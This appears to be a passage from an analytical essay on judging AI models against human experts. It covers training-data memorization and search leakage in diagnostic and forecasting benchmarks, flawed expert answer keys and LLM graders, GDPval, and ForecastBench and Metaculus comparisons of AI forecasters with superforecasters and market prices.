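It is easier to use cases that the model can't have read. The six diagnostic vignettes on which o1-preview scored 97% have never been public, so memory of published text can't explain that score. But six vignettes are too few to measure its lead over physicians, and they remain a safe test only if nobody trains a model on them. The emergency-room patients are better evidence, because there are more of them and their records were private. Other factors may have helped o1 at triage, but it had not read published reports about these patients.

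For the 143 published cases, Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview's accuracy before and after its training cutoff of October 2023. Its list included the right diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, and they found no significant difference (*p* = 0.59). The percentages imply 87 correct out of 109 earlier cases and 25 out of 34 later ones. The drop is 6.3 points, with a standard error of

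√(0.798 × 0.202/109 + 0.735 × 0.265/34) ≈ 0.085.

The 95% interval for the drop therefore runs from about −10 to +23 points. This is consistent with the model having no memory of the cases, or with memory having added 20 points to its earlier score. A test of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a drop only if the true drop is at least about 24 points.

Nori and colleagues held back their 56 most recent cases, from 2024 and 2025, partly to check for memorization. The AI systems scored better on these cases than on the older ones, which is the opposite of what memorization would produce. Memorization also seems unlikely to explain most of their 60-point lead over the physicians. But one of the paper's captions describes the recent cases as "provably outside the training corpora," while the text claims only that most of them came after the models' cutoffs, so the check is weaker than the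 caption implies.

Even a large before-and-after comparison can mislead. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, scored five leading models on forecasting questions whose answers became known at least 30 days after the model's cutoff. No model could have memorized an answer, yet four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions. A model's information is most complete for the period near its cutoff and then goes stale. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate this effect from memorization, however many questions are used. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out memorization either. Staleness probably matters less in diagnosis, since diseases change more slowly than the news, but the later cases may still be harder or easier than the earlier ones.

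They suggest two ways around the problem. A model's knowledge goes stale gradually, so a sudden drop in performance exactly at the training cutoff suggests that it remembered earlier answers. Researchers can also subtract from that drop the change in performance of a similar model that could not have seen any of the answers. In diagnosis, physicians could provide a similar comparison. If they had worked on all 143 published cases and also done six points worse on the later ones, the likely explanation would be that the later cases were harder.

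### Where memory helps most

Zhang and Stadie also work out how much a partial memory is worth. Suppose a model would honestly forecast *p*, the outcome is *y*, and memory moves the forecast a fraction *m* of the way toward *y*. The remaining error is (1 − *m*)(*p* − *y*), so the Brier penalty falls by

(*p* − *y*)² × *m*(2 − *m*).

A model that moves its forecast halfway towards the correct answer gets three-quarters of the benefit of remembering the answer perfectly. The benefit is largest where the forecast would have been furthest off had the model not seen the answer.

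Researchers tested the effect of seeing answers beforehand by training two copies of a model on the same documents about 988 questions, except that only one copy's documents gave the outcomes. One document per question that gave the outcome improved that copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the improvement was 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of the questions as on the easiest. This matters for departures from expert consensus because experts often get surprising outcomes wrong too, so an answer the model remembers can look like good independent judgment.

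Zhang and Stadie compared four leading models with models from other companies and found no significant drop at any model's own cutoff. But the comparison could easily have missed effects smaller than 0.05 to 0.11 on the Brier scale, depending on the model. A second comparison, with forecasts that older models in the same family had made in real time, showed a drop of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's cutoff of December 2025. All 304 of Microsoft's cases predate that cutoff, so the test loses the partial protection it had with o3 when it is run on GPT-5.5. Anyone who updates the model therefore also has to update the cases.

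### Forecasting events that have already happened

A live forecasting test can take months or years, so researchers often use backtests, in which they ask a model about past events as if the outcomes were still unknown. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answers can leak into a backtest.

One way a backtest can reveal answers is through the choice of questions. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if the question appears in a 2025 backtest that includes only settled questions, the answer must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another revealed their answers this way. Writing questions from old news stories causes a related problem. One such question was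 whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask unless one had been found there.

Search tools are a bigger problem. Researchers usually tell the search engine to return only pages from before a certain date, but Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October. Even correctly dated results can reflect hindsight. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic.

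El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how common such leaks are, using about 390 settled questions. Despite the date filters, at least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. For a question about North Korean missile tests with a 2021 cutoff, Google returned a 2017 database that its publisher had kept updating through 2023, and a 2016 article with a link in the margin to news of a launch in December 2023. Some pages showed the wrong date for their last update. Others revealed the answer by omission, such as a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war.

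A language model then forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned a page containing the answer. With leak-free pages, its Brier score was 0.242, hardly better than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. With the pages that leaked most, its score was 0.108. These were the worst-affected questions, so the average effect on a backtest would be smaller.

Developers can try to filter out the leaks. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) estimated in *AIA Forecaster* that 1.65% of their forecasting system's search results contained leaks. A language model flagged 236 of 4,411 results as suspicious. A manual check of 502 results found 25 real leaks, 16 of which the model had flagged, and about one in five of its flags was correct. At those rates, the model caught about 47 leaks in the full set and missed about 26.

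The true leak rate may be higher. Flagged results made up 16% of the manual check but only 5% of the full set, which makes the detector look better at catching leaks than it is. The check found leaks in nine of its 421 unflagged results. At that rate, the 4,175 unflagged results in the full set would contain about 89 leaks, and leaks would make up about 3% of the full set.

Even a 1.65% leak rate among search results can affect many questions, because each forecast may draw on many results. If leaks occur at random, a forecast that uses 20 results has a 28% chance of including at least one leak. In an audit of another forecasting system, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports at least one flagged result for 14 of the 76 questions that used web search.

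Alur and colleagues also checked whether leaks had changed their results by removing every flagged response, which moved the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. This is good evidence that the leaks they caught made little difference, but it can't measure the effect of those they missed. They corroborated their results on a small set of live questions, where no answer existed to leak. They dismissed as illusory a different model's apparent win over the market in a backtest. That model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.1076 against the market's 0.1106, but 17% of its news queries had leaked, affecting 57% of the questions.

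*OracleProto* (2026) gives a better-checked estimate of how many leaks get past its own filter. A model labeled 137 of 10,000 search results that remained after filtering as leaks, and human reviewers confirmed all 137. The reviewers found no leaks among 1,000 results that the model had labeled clean. That is still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 0.3%, so the true share of leaks is probably between 1.4% and 1.7%.

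### Models and financial analysts

Finance researchers call this problem look-ahead bias. Suppose a researcher compares a model with analysts who predicted in 2019 whether an airline's profits would rise in 2020. Unlike the analysts, a model trained in 2024 has information about the pandemic from its training data, even if the researcher gives it only the airline's 2019 accounts. Telling the model to ignore later events doesn't remove that information.

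The accounts may also contain hindsight. Paleka and colleagues mention that in 2002 Enron drastically revised its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and that many databases no longer show the original numbers. A model using the revised numbers has information that no analyst had at the time.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) offers a test that treats each prediction as a genuine forecast plus a contribution from memory. The contribution from memory should be larger for the companies and periods the model remembers best. In two applications, including one that used earnings calls to predict companies' investment two quarters later, a non-trivial share of the apparent predictive power came from memory. One difficulty with the test is that a model may also predict much-discussed companies better for legitimate reasons.

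According to *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026), much of the models' apparent excess return in trading vanished when a testing framework called FINSABER controlled for look-ahead bias and survivorship bias, which comes from testing only on companies that survived. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of the field, recommends, among other safeguards, that models cite evidence published before the date of the decision. Such citations make a forecast easier to check, but a model that has memorized the outcome can still find old evidence to support it.

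### What each safeguard can rule out

| Safeguard | Rules out | Doesn't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished cases | Memory of published answers | Hints in the case text |
| Cases from after the training cutoff | Memory, if the cutoff date is accurate | Later cases being easier or harder |
| Reworded questions | Reliance on exact wording | Memory of the underlying answer |
| Filtered search results | Most obvious leaks | Leaks that the filter misses |
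| Stored copies of old web pages | Later edits and new links | A modern search engine ranking the pages with hindsight |
| Answers recorded before the outcome is known | Memory and leakage of the outcome | Copying the experts' opinions |

Stated cutoff dates are especially suspect. Alur and colleagues give o3's cutoff as May 2024 in one place and October 2023 in another. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated date, or using only events from after the model's release. A question can also stay open for a long time while relevant news appears, so *WorldReasoner* (2026) excludes any question that opened before a model's cutoff.

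The hospital's own records avoid most of these problems, because its 400 fever patients are probably not in any training data. But the charts can still reveal the diagnosis. If a chart includes an order for an artery biopsy, the model can infer that somebody already suspected arteritis. The hospital should give the model only what was in the chart when the physicians committed to their own diagnosis, with later notes, orders and billing codes removed.

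## Who decides the right answer when experts write the answer key?

Even a model that has never seen the answers can get a misleading score if some of them are wrong. The reference standard, which is the answer a study treats as correct, is often an expert's opinion. When the model is right and that expert is wrong, the model loses a point, even though these are the cases that would justify letting it depart from expert consensus.

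Suppose an expert writes the answer key for 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 90% of them right. A model gets 95% right, and its mistakes are independent of the expert's. The model matches the key when both are right or both are wrong, so its score is

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86.

The model scores 86% even though it is more accurate than the key. It disagrees with the key on 140 questions and is right on 95 of them, or 68%, but gets no credit for those answers. A perfect model would score only 90%, so any model that scores higher must share some of the key's mistakes.

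Now a second expert, who is also right 90% of the time, takes the same test. If her mistakes are independent of the key's, she scores 82%. If she makes the same mistakes as the key, she scores 100% and beats the model by 14 points, despite being less accurate. She ties the model if she misses 30 of the 100 questions that the key gets wrong, and beats it if she misses more. Experts with the same training could easily share that many mistakes, and a model that learned from their textbooks can gain points in the same way.

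### How much of the answer is opinion?

The problem shrinks as the reference standard becomes more independent of anyone's opinion. This is a rough ranking, from most independent to least:

| Reference standard | Example | How opinion gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Later events and deaths | Which Turkish patients developed delayed cerebral ischemia | Doctors have to recognize the event |
| Biopsies and experiments | The cancers in the German mammography study | Pathologists read the samples |
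| Adjudicated panels | The two consultants who settled which children had fractures | Panelists may share mistakes |
| Single graders | The radiologist who reviewed the lung nodule discrepancies | One person's habits count as truth |
| Rubrics | The scoring guide for o1-preview's management cases | Good answers that the writers didn't foresee earn nothing |
| Language models | The judge in Microsoft's benchmark | The grader may share the tested model's mistakes |

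Even the top of the table involves some judgment. Whether a patient died is a fact, but the cause on the death certificate is a doctor's opinion. The feverish woman's artery biopsy could look normal even if she has arteritis, because the inflammation is patchy.

The order also isn't strict. The judge in Microsoft's benchmark checked answers against published diagnoses, which are a better standard than a specialist panel's guesses from the first paragraph of the chart.

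Changing the answer key can change a study's conclusion. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) asked people to label 50 knee X-rays with and without help from an AI. The AI clearly made them more accurate when scored against the dataset's original labels, but the benefit was smaller and less consistent when scored against an independent radiologist's standard. The new standard also excluded 23 X-rays as ambiguous, and a test on the other 27 could easily miss a real benefit. Of those 27, 21 had the same correct answer, so always giving that answer would have matched the AI's accuracy of 77.8%.

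Other findings stay the same when the answer key changes. *SoundnessBench* (2026) had language models judge 327 research proposals. The models approved about 65% of the unsound ones, whether the labels came from a machine learning conference or from experts who read only the proposals. This consistency strengthens the evidence that the models are too optimistic, although both sets of labels are researchers' opinions. A harsher prompt changed the result far more than the choice of labels did, raising the share of unsound proposals the models caught to about 85%.

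### Language models as graders

Researchers use language models as graders mainly because experts are slow and expensive. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, and a language model decides which criteria each answer meets. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the grader is GPT-4.1, or GPT-5.4 for a version aimed at professionals. In the results OpenAI published with *GPT-6 Astra*, the new model scored 63.4% on the professional version and Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9%, with GPT-5.4 grading both.

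An older model may be good enough to grade replies, because checking whether a reply tells someone to call an ambulance is easier than writing a good reply. But if physicians based a criterion on a mistaken guideline, even a perfect grader will deduct points from a model that correctly contradicts the guideline.

Shared mistakes matter more when models help create the key. *False Confidence* (2026) tested a model that outlines the bones in neck scans against two keys for the same 76 images. Experts made one key, and a second model, trained partly on the same expert outlines as the tested model, made the other. The tested model looked more accurate by the second model's key because the two models made similar mistakes. A difference in accuracy between groups of patients also went from statistically insignificant (*p* = 0.27) to significant (*p* = 0.026), though the tested model's outlines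 were the same.

Artificial Analysis uses models from three companies as graders in one of its tests to limit favoritism. This should help if each model gives higher scores to its own family's style, but less so if all three learned the same misconception from the internet.

### When professionals choose the better work

Much professional work has no test, like a biopsy, that can settle which answer is right. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals therefore judge which of two pieces of work is better. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and film editing. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience based the tasks on their own work, and a typical task would take one of them about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other people in the same occupation compare a model's work with a professional's without being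 told which is which. A comparison takes more than an hour on average.

In the 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1 came first, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals. A later *GDPval* poster reported about 74% for the top model. By April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gave 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures include ties, and the public leaderboard lists outright wins separately, according to Epoch AI.

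The newest results no longer compare models with people. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead reported ratings from GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis' version of GDPval. These are Elo ratings, like those in chess, and depend on a model's wins and losses against other models. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1,866, on a scale that sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600. Such ratings can help someone choose a model, but they can't show whether to believe that model over a lawyer.

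The earlier results do compare models with professionals, and a preference for the model's work is some evidence that it is accurate. An accountant who spends an hour on two spreadsheets will probably notice many of the wrong totals. When graders in the 2025 paper preferred the professional's work, the most common reason was that the model had not fully followed instructions.

But graders also reward appearance. GPT-5 was the most accurate model, yet Claude Opus 4.1 came first overall and was particularly strong in formatting and slide layout. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude won 48% of comparisons on PowerPoint files and only 14% on plain text. Some of that gap may come from the tasks, since plain text tasks tend to belong to different occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues also raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points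 with a prompt to check its work, mostly for formatting problems.

The graders also may not have been fully blind to which model wrote each answer, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok.

Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to review tasks that GPT-5 had lost. In 23% of the ratings, the reviewers thought GPT-5's work was better. They rated its work bad or catastrophic in about 29% and catastrophic in roughly 3%, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis. A win rate counts those failures the same as a loss over an ugly slide. The review covered only GPT-5's losses, so, like the review of rib fractures, it could favor only one side.

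Two human graders agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with humans 66% of the time. If there were no ties and graders made independent mistakes, 71% agreement would mean each grader picked the better work about 82% of the time. Even a model that did better work on every task would then win only about 82% of comparisons.

The larger difficulty is that graders can reward only the accuracy they recognize. If a model bases a tax memo on a correct reading of the law that most accountants reject, an accountant grading it would probably prefer a conventional memo. GDPval's results are therefore a good reason to give a model well-defined work that a professional will check, but a weak reason to let it contradict most of the profession.

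One outside check is whether people use the models more for work where the models' GDPval scores have improved. OpenAI's researchers found a correlation of 0.34 across 19 kinds of business department between the models' GDPval gains on a department's work and the growth in that department's use, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With only 19 departments, the 95% interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so there may be no relationship. Usage also reflects what people like, which isn't always what is correct.

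### Legal judgment

Law is harder still. A court's ruling can be used to check a model's prediction of how the court would rule, but not its view of how the court should rule, because on that question the ruling is another expert opinion, although one the state enforces.

*AppellateGen* (2026) tests models on writing appeal judgments and uses a language model to grade them. Four legal experts checked the grader on 50 cases. When grading meant sorting cases into categories, the grader and the experts agreed with a kappa of 0.452, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper calls this substantial, but it is moderate on most scales. With two equally common categories, it would mean agreeing on about 73% of cases. The grader's ratings correlated fairly well with the experts' on the verdict (0.77), but less well on consistency with the facts (0.45).

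In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), people compared judgments drafted by models and by a human expert. They praised Claude 3's reasoning and use of case law, and often mistook its work for a human's because it was structured, detailed and professional in tone. A judgment can have all of those qualities and still misapply the law. Artificial Analysis guards against this in a test of 120 legal tasks by checking the work against the source documents. Work that contains a material hallucination (an important claim the model made up) gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion in the rubric.

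Courts often ask whether somebody acted reasonably, which plausibly depends on what ordinary people consider reasonable. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared 26 language models with human participants on 25 such questions. The models' answers generally tracked people's, but varied less and tended to favor governments and corporations more. No later event could show that the models were right and the people wrong. If reasonableness does depend on ordinary opinion, the models' tilt is an error almost by definition.

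Researchers can learn something about a legal model without an answer key. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) puts 20 model setups in the role of judge and tests how far arguments from other models of differing ability sway them. If a verdict depends on which side had the better advocate, the model's judgment deserves less trust, whichever verdict is correct. But a model that gives the same verdict regardless of the advocates could still be wrong.

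### Working with a doubtful key

One remedy is to have new experts judge the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the model. In the worked example, suppose the new judges are right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes. They will side with the model on about 90 of the 140 disputed questions, or 64%, which is close to the 68% that the model actually got right. But if they are equally accurate and repeat half of the key's mistakes, they will side with the model on only about 50, or 36%. Blinding prevents favoritism but doesn't remove beliefs that the judges share with whoever wrote the key. The review also misses the five questions that the model and the key both got wrong.

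Another approach is to estimate everyone's accuracy from how often they agree. Suppose two sources are right with probabilities *a*₁ and *a*₂, whether the true answer is yes or no, and make independent mistakes. If they agree on a share *A* of the questions, then

2*A* − 1 = (2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1).

Three sources give three of these equations, which is enough to solve for all three accuracies without knowing a single correct answer. In the example, the model agrees with each expert 86% of the time, and the experts agree with each other 82% of the time. For the model,

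(2*a* − 1)² = 0.72 × 0.72 / 0.64 = 0.81,

so *a* is 95%, which is correct.

If the second expert repeats half of the first one's mistakes, the experts agree 90% of the time, and the same calculation gives about 90% for the model and 95% for each expert, the reverse of their true accuracies. No one can detect the error from the three agreement rates alone, because the equations fit them perfectly whether or not the experts share mistakes. More elaborate statistical models can allow for some shared mistakes, but only by assuming how the experts' mistakes are related.

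*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) recommends reporting results separately by how strongly the experts agree, especially when even experts score low. It also warns against judging a model by an overall accuracy below 80% on yes-or-no questions. Separating the results keeps questions that divide experts from lowering everyone's score. However, this approach relies on agreement as a sign that the key is right, and a whole profession can agree on a mistake, as geologists did about continental drift.

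Waiting for outcomes avoids the need to trust another expert, but it assumes that the outcome will become known whichever side the hospital believes, and that treatment won't obscure it. If the feverish woman gets steroids and recovers, her recovery doesn't prove that she had arteritis, because steroids suppress many kinds of inflammation. The hospital could instead plan a biopsy whenever the model and the physicians disagree about arteritis, since a biopsy can still show the disease for some time after steroids begin.

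## Do AI forecasters beat the best human forecasters and the market?

The vote count settles a disagreement between election forecasters, with no need to plan a test such as a biopsy. Each forecaster states a probability beforehand, and everyone later learns who was closer, whichever forecast they had believed. No expert has to write an answer key, and no model can have memorized an outcome that doesn't exist yet. Acting on a forecast also rarely obscures the outcome, as treating a patient can.

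Forecasting records are limited because they cover only questions with definite answers, and mostly ones that resolve soon. A forecast of next month's unemployment rate can be scored within weeks, but a forecast for 2040 can't be scored for years.

### How ForecastBench keeps score

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which Alur and colleagues call the most widely used academic benchmark for forecasting. Epoch AI notes that all of the benchmark's questions are about events whose outcomes aren't yet known.

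*The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), traces ForecastBench's scoring through the benchmark's published code. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions," which software generates from regularly updated sources such as Yahoo! Finance, Wikipedia and a database of armed conflicts. The other half are "market questions" from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, where people bet on events or pool their forecasts. On a betting site, a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and sells for 36 cents implies a probability of about 36%. ForecastBench treats pooled forecasts the same way, so "market price" here refers to both.

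Market prices are a reasonable stand-in for expert consensus. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts in which collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened. But some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias, so a forecaster who departs from the price can sometimes be right.

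ForecastBench compares AI models with 39 superforecasters, who forecast once, in July 2024. About eight of them answered each question, and ForecastBench uses the median of their forecasts. Today's models answer different questions, so differences in raw Brier scores (average squared errors) would partly reflect how hard the questions were.

ForecastBench therefore adjusts for difficulty. On its tournament leaderboard, where entrants may use any tools they like, it measures the difficulty of a market question by the market's own error. If the forecast is *p*, the market price on the day forecasts are due is *m*, and the outcome is *y*, the adjusted score is

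(*p* − *y*)² − (*m* − *y*)².

Suppose the market probability of an event is 60%, a forecaster gives it 80%, and it happens. The forecaster's adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.16 = −0.12. A negative average means the forecaster did better than the market.

### From a clear human lead to likely parity

Alur and colleagues report that on the July 2024 questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.111, the best language model 0.133 and members of the public 0.145. The superforecasters' lead over the models was too large to be explained by chance. They were still ahead of every model in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025).

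By January 2026 superforecasters led the best model by 0.017. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds equated this to about one year of progress, since the best model's score had improved from 0.117 to 0.102 over the previous year. They extrapolated that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

It happened a little sooner than their central estimate. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and in July the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from a company called Cassi AI, generates search queries, gathers recent news, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model weigh their reasoning. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market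 questions. The institute considers that significant because those questions often require judgment about one-off events, while looking up a lot of numbers helps with dataset questions.

The institute reported a one-sided *p* of 0.41 for the overall comparison between Cassi's system and the superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time. The *p*-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

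The test found no clear difference, but it was so imprecise that it could easily have missed a real lead for either side. By Dominus's count, only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved, and those 57 count for as much in the overall score as 521 dataset questions. The 95% interval for the superforecasters' adjusted score on market questions is 0.034 wide, twice the gap that had represented a year of AI progress. The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

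### Human forecasts from 2024

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within days in *Not So Fast*. Its main complaint is that the institute compared continually improving machines with human forecasts from a single exercise two years earlier. The superforecasters in that exercise worked largely alone and made few updates, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment cites randomized trials in which teams consistently did better than individuals. The institute also lists the age of the human forecasts as a caveat and concedes that its statistical extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

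The objection about working conditions is strong, for the same reason that Microsoft's lone generalists were a poor substitute for a hospital team. The age of the forecasts is a subtler problem because it could favor either side. ForecastBench compares each forecaster with market prices at the time. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because AI systems now trade in these markets, the superforecasters were compared with an easier benchmark than today's models are. If prices have become less accurate, the reverse is true.

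Good Judgment also doubts that the market questions require much judgment. It points to two of the institute's own examples: whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Anyone can look up relevant statistics for both, so a record on such questions is weaker evidence of how well a system would judge a new geopolitical crisis.

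Changes in the published scores can also be misleading. Since March 2026, ForecastBench has reported a Brier Index, on which always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that the superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August they trailed Cassi by 75.6 to 76.6, although their forecasts and their adjusted score of −0.0173 had not changed. Their index fell because, as Dominus explains, ForecastBench calculates it by adding the market's average error across all questions back to each adjusted score, and that average had risen by 37%. Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220, so its lead was about 0.005.

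A new round of human forecasts would settle much of this. The institute planned one for fall 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. In mid-November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July report as evidence that AI equals or beats the top humans.

### Bots and professionals at Metaculus

Metaculus, one of the forecasting sites that supply ForecastBench's questions, collects new human forecasts every season and hides them from the AI systems, or bots. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answered 99 of them. Metaculus picked ten bots to compete against the Pros based on their results on the other questions, so a bot couldn't make the team through luck on the shared ones. It then combined each team's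 forecasts, usually by taking the median.

The latest results come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Significant lead for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
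| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap is tiny compared with how much the scores vary from question to question (*p* = 0.935). Good Judgment's July post cites Metaculus as evidence that the Pros win "by a large margin," but that isn't true of either season of 2026.

In spring the Pros had the better score on 64% of the questions, but the average scores were nearly equal because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Individual Pros still have an edge over individual bots. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four of the ten did in summer. Rankings of individuals involve more luck than the team comparison, but they suggest that part of the bots' strength comes from combining them. In spring the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, compared with −1.25 for the ten bots combined.

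Adding weaker bots made the team worse, and a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08. The evidence for parity therefore applies to a few specialized systems. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them.

Results were similar in an open contest, the Metaculus Cup, where AI systems held five of the top ten places in August, according to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. A year earlier de Neufville, a forecaster who now works with one of the AI companies, had written that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. These live results are better evidence than claims of parity based on backtests, in which answers can leak through search results. *AI forecasting in 2026* does not treat those claims as conclusive and recommends more live tournaments.

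### What did the forecasters add to the price?

For each market question, ForecastBench's entrants receive the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due, so they can get a good score by repeating the consensus. The superforecasters received the price too, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

Some models seem to do little more than copy market prices. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown. That correlation alone doesn't prove copying, though, because on half of the market questions the price is within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and any competent forecaster will usually agree with such prices.

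Dominus compared entrants with the market. Of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. Two did significantly better, Cassi's May entry and the superforecasters' median, but neither result remained significant after a correction for running so many tests. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market, and if all of them were exactly as good as the market, luck alone would make about two look significantly better.

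Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters deserve an uncorrected test because other people had already singled them out. On that test both beat the market, with *p* = 0.004 for Cassi and *p* = 0.017 for the superforecasters. The argument is sound for the superforecasters, who were the human reference before anyone knew how they would do. It is weaker for Cassi, because the institute singled out its system for topping the same leaderboard, and the highest score among hundreds of entries is probably partly due to luck.

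The headline count also needs a correction. Dominus describes it as a comparison with the price that entrants saw, but the test uses ForecastBench's adjusted score, which relies on the price ten days later. The later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843 for the earlier one on 3,175 questions with both prices. Some of the 442 may therefore have done no worse than the price they saw, and the two leaders probably beat that price by more than the test suggests. A cruder count on the published leaderboard uses the earlier price. Copying that price would have earned 70.9 index points, and 204 of 273 entries scored that or less.

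Other parts of the reanalysis hold up well. Applying the formula Dominus gives to the adjusted scores produces the published index scores. Alur and colleagues also found that the superforecasters beat the market on 76 market questions from the July 2024 round, by 0.0225 compared with Dominus's 0.0173.

The institute ran some of its own models twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without. Dominus calculates that seeing the price raised their scores by a median of about 16 index points. The models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it, which is still lower than the price alone would have scored.

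The size of that benefit is uncertain. Vaticinus Research (2026), an anonymous group that builds forecasting systems, ran a similar comparison on the July 2024 round in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*. Seeing the price typically improved a model's Brier score by 0.033. A rise from 51.5 to 68.1 on the index corresponds to a Brier improvement of about 0.13, four times as much. The price helped in both analyses, and the gap may be because they cover different rounds and models.

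### Does adding a model improve on the market?

A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still have information that the market's forecast doesn't reflect. One way to test for this is to combine the two forecasts and check whether the combination is more accurate than the market alone. If it is, the forecaster has incremental skill.

Let *M* be the market's Brier score, *P* the model's, and *D* the average squared difference between their probabilities. If the mixture gives the model a weight of *w* and the market 1 − *w*, its Brier score is

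(1 − *w*)*M* + *wP* − *w*(1 − *w*)*D*.

The last term is the benefit of having two different opinions. A model that copies the price has *D* = 0, so mixing it in achieves nothing. A model that is worse than the market can still improve the mixture at some weight, as long as *P* − *M* is smaller than *D*. The best weight for the model is then

*w* = ½ − (*P* − *M*)/(2*D*).

Alur and colleagues ran this test on the AIA Forecaster, which they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten AI agents search the news and make separate forecasts. A supervising agent investigates their disagreements, and a final step moves the combined probability away from 50%, because language models' forecasts tend to be too close to it. The team tested the system on 322 heavily traded markets about politics, economics and technology, at five dates each. The AIA Forecaster scored 0.126 and the market 0.111, where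 lower is better. Combining the two, with about a third of the weight on the AIA Forecaster, gave a score of 0.106.

The figures are consistent with the formula. They imply a *D* of about 0.043, or a typical difference of 21 percentage points between the forecast and the price, and a best weight for the model of about a third. The system was less accurate than the market on average, but its disagreements with the market contained useful information.

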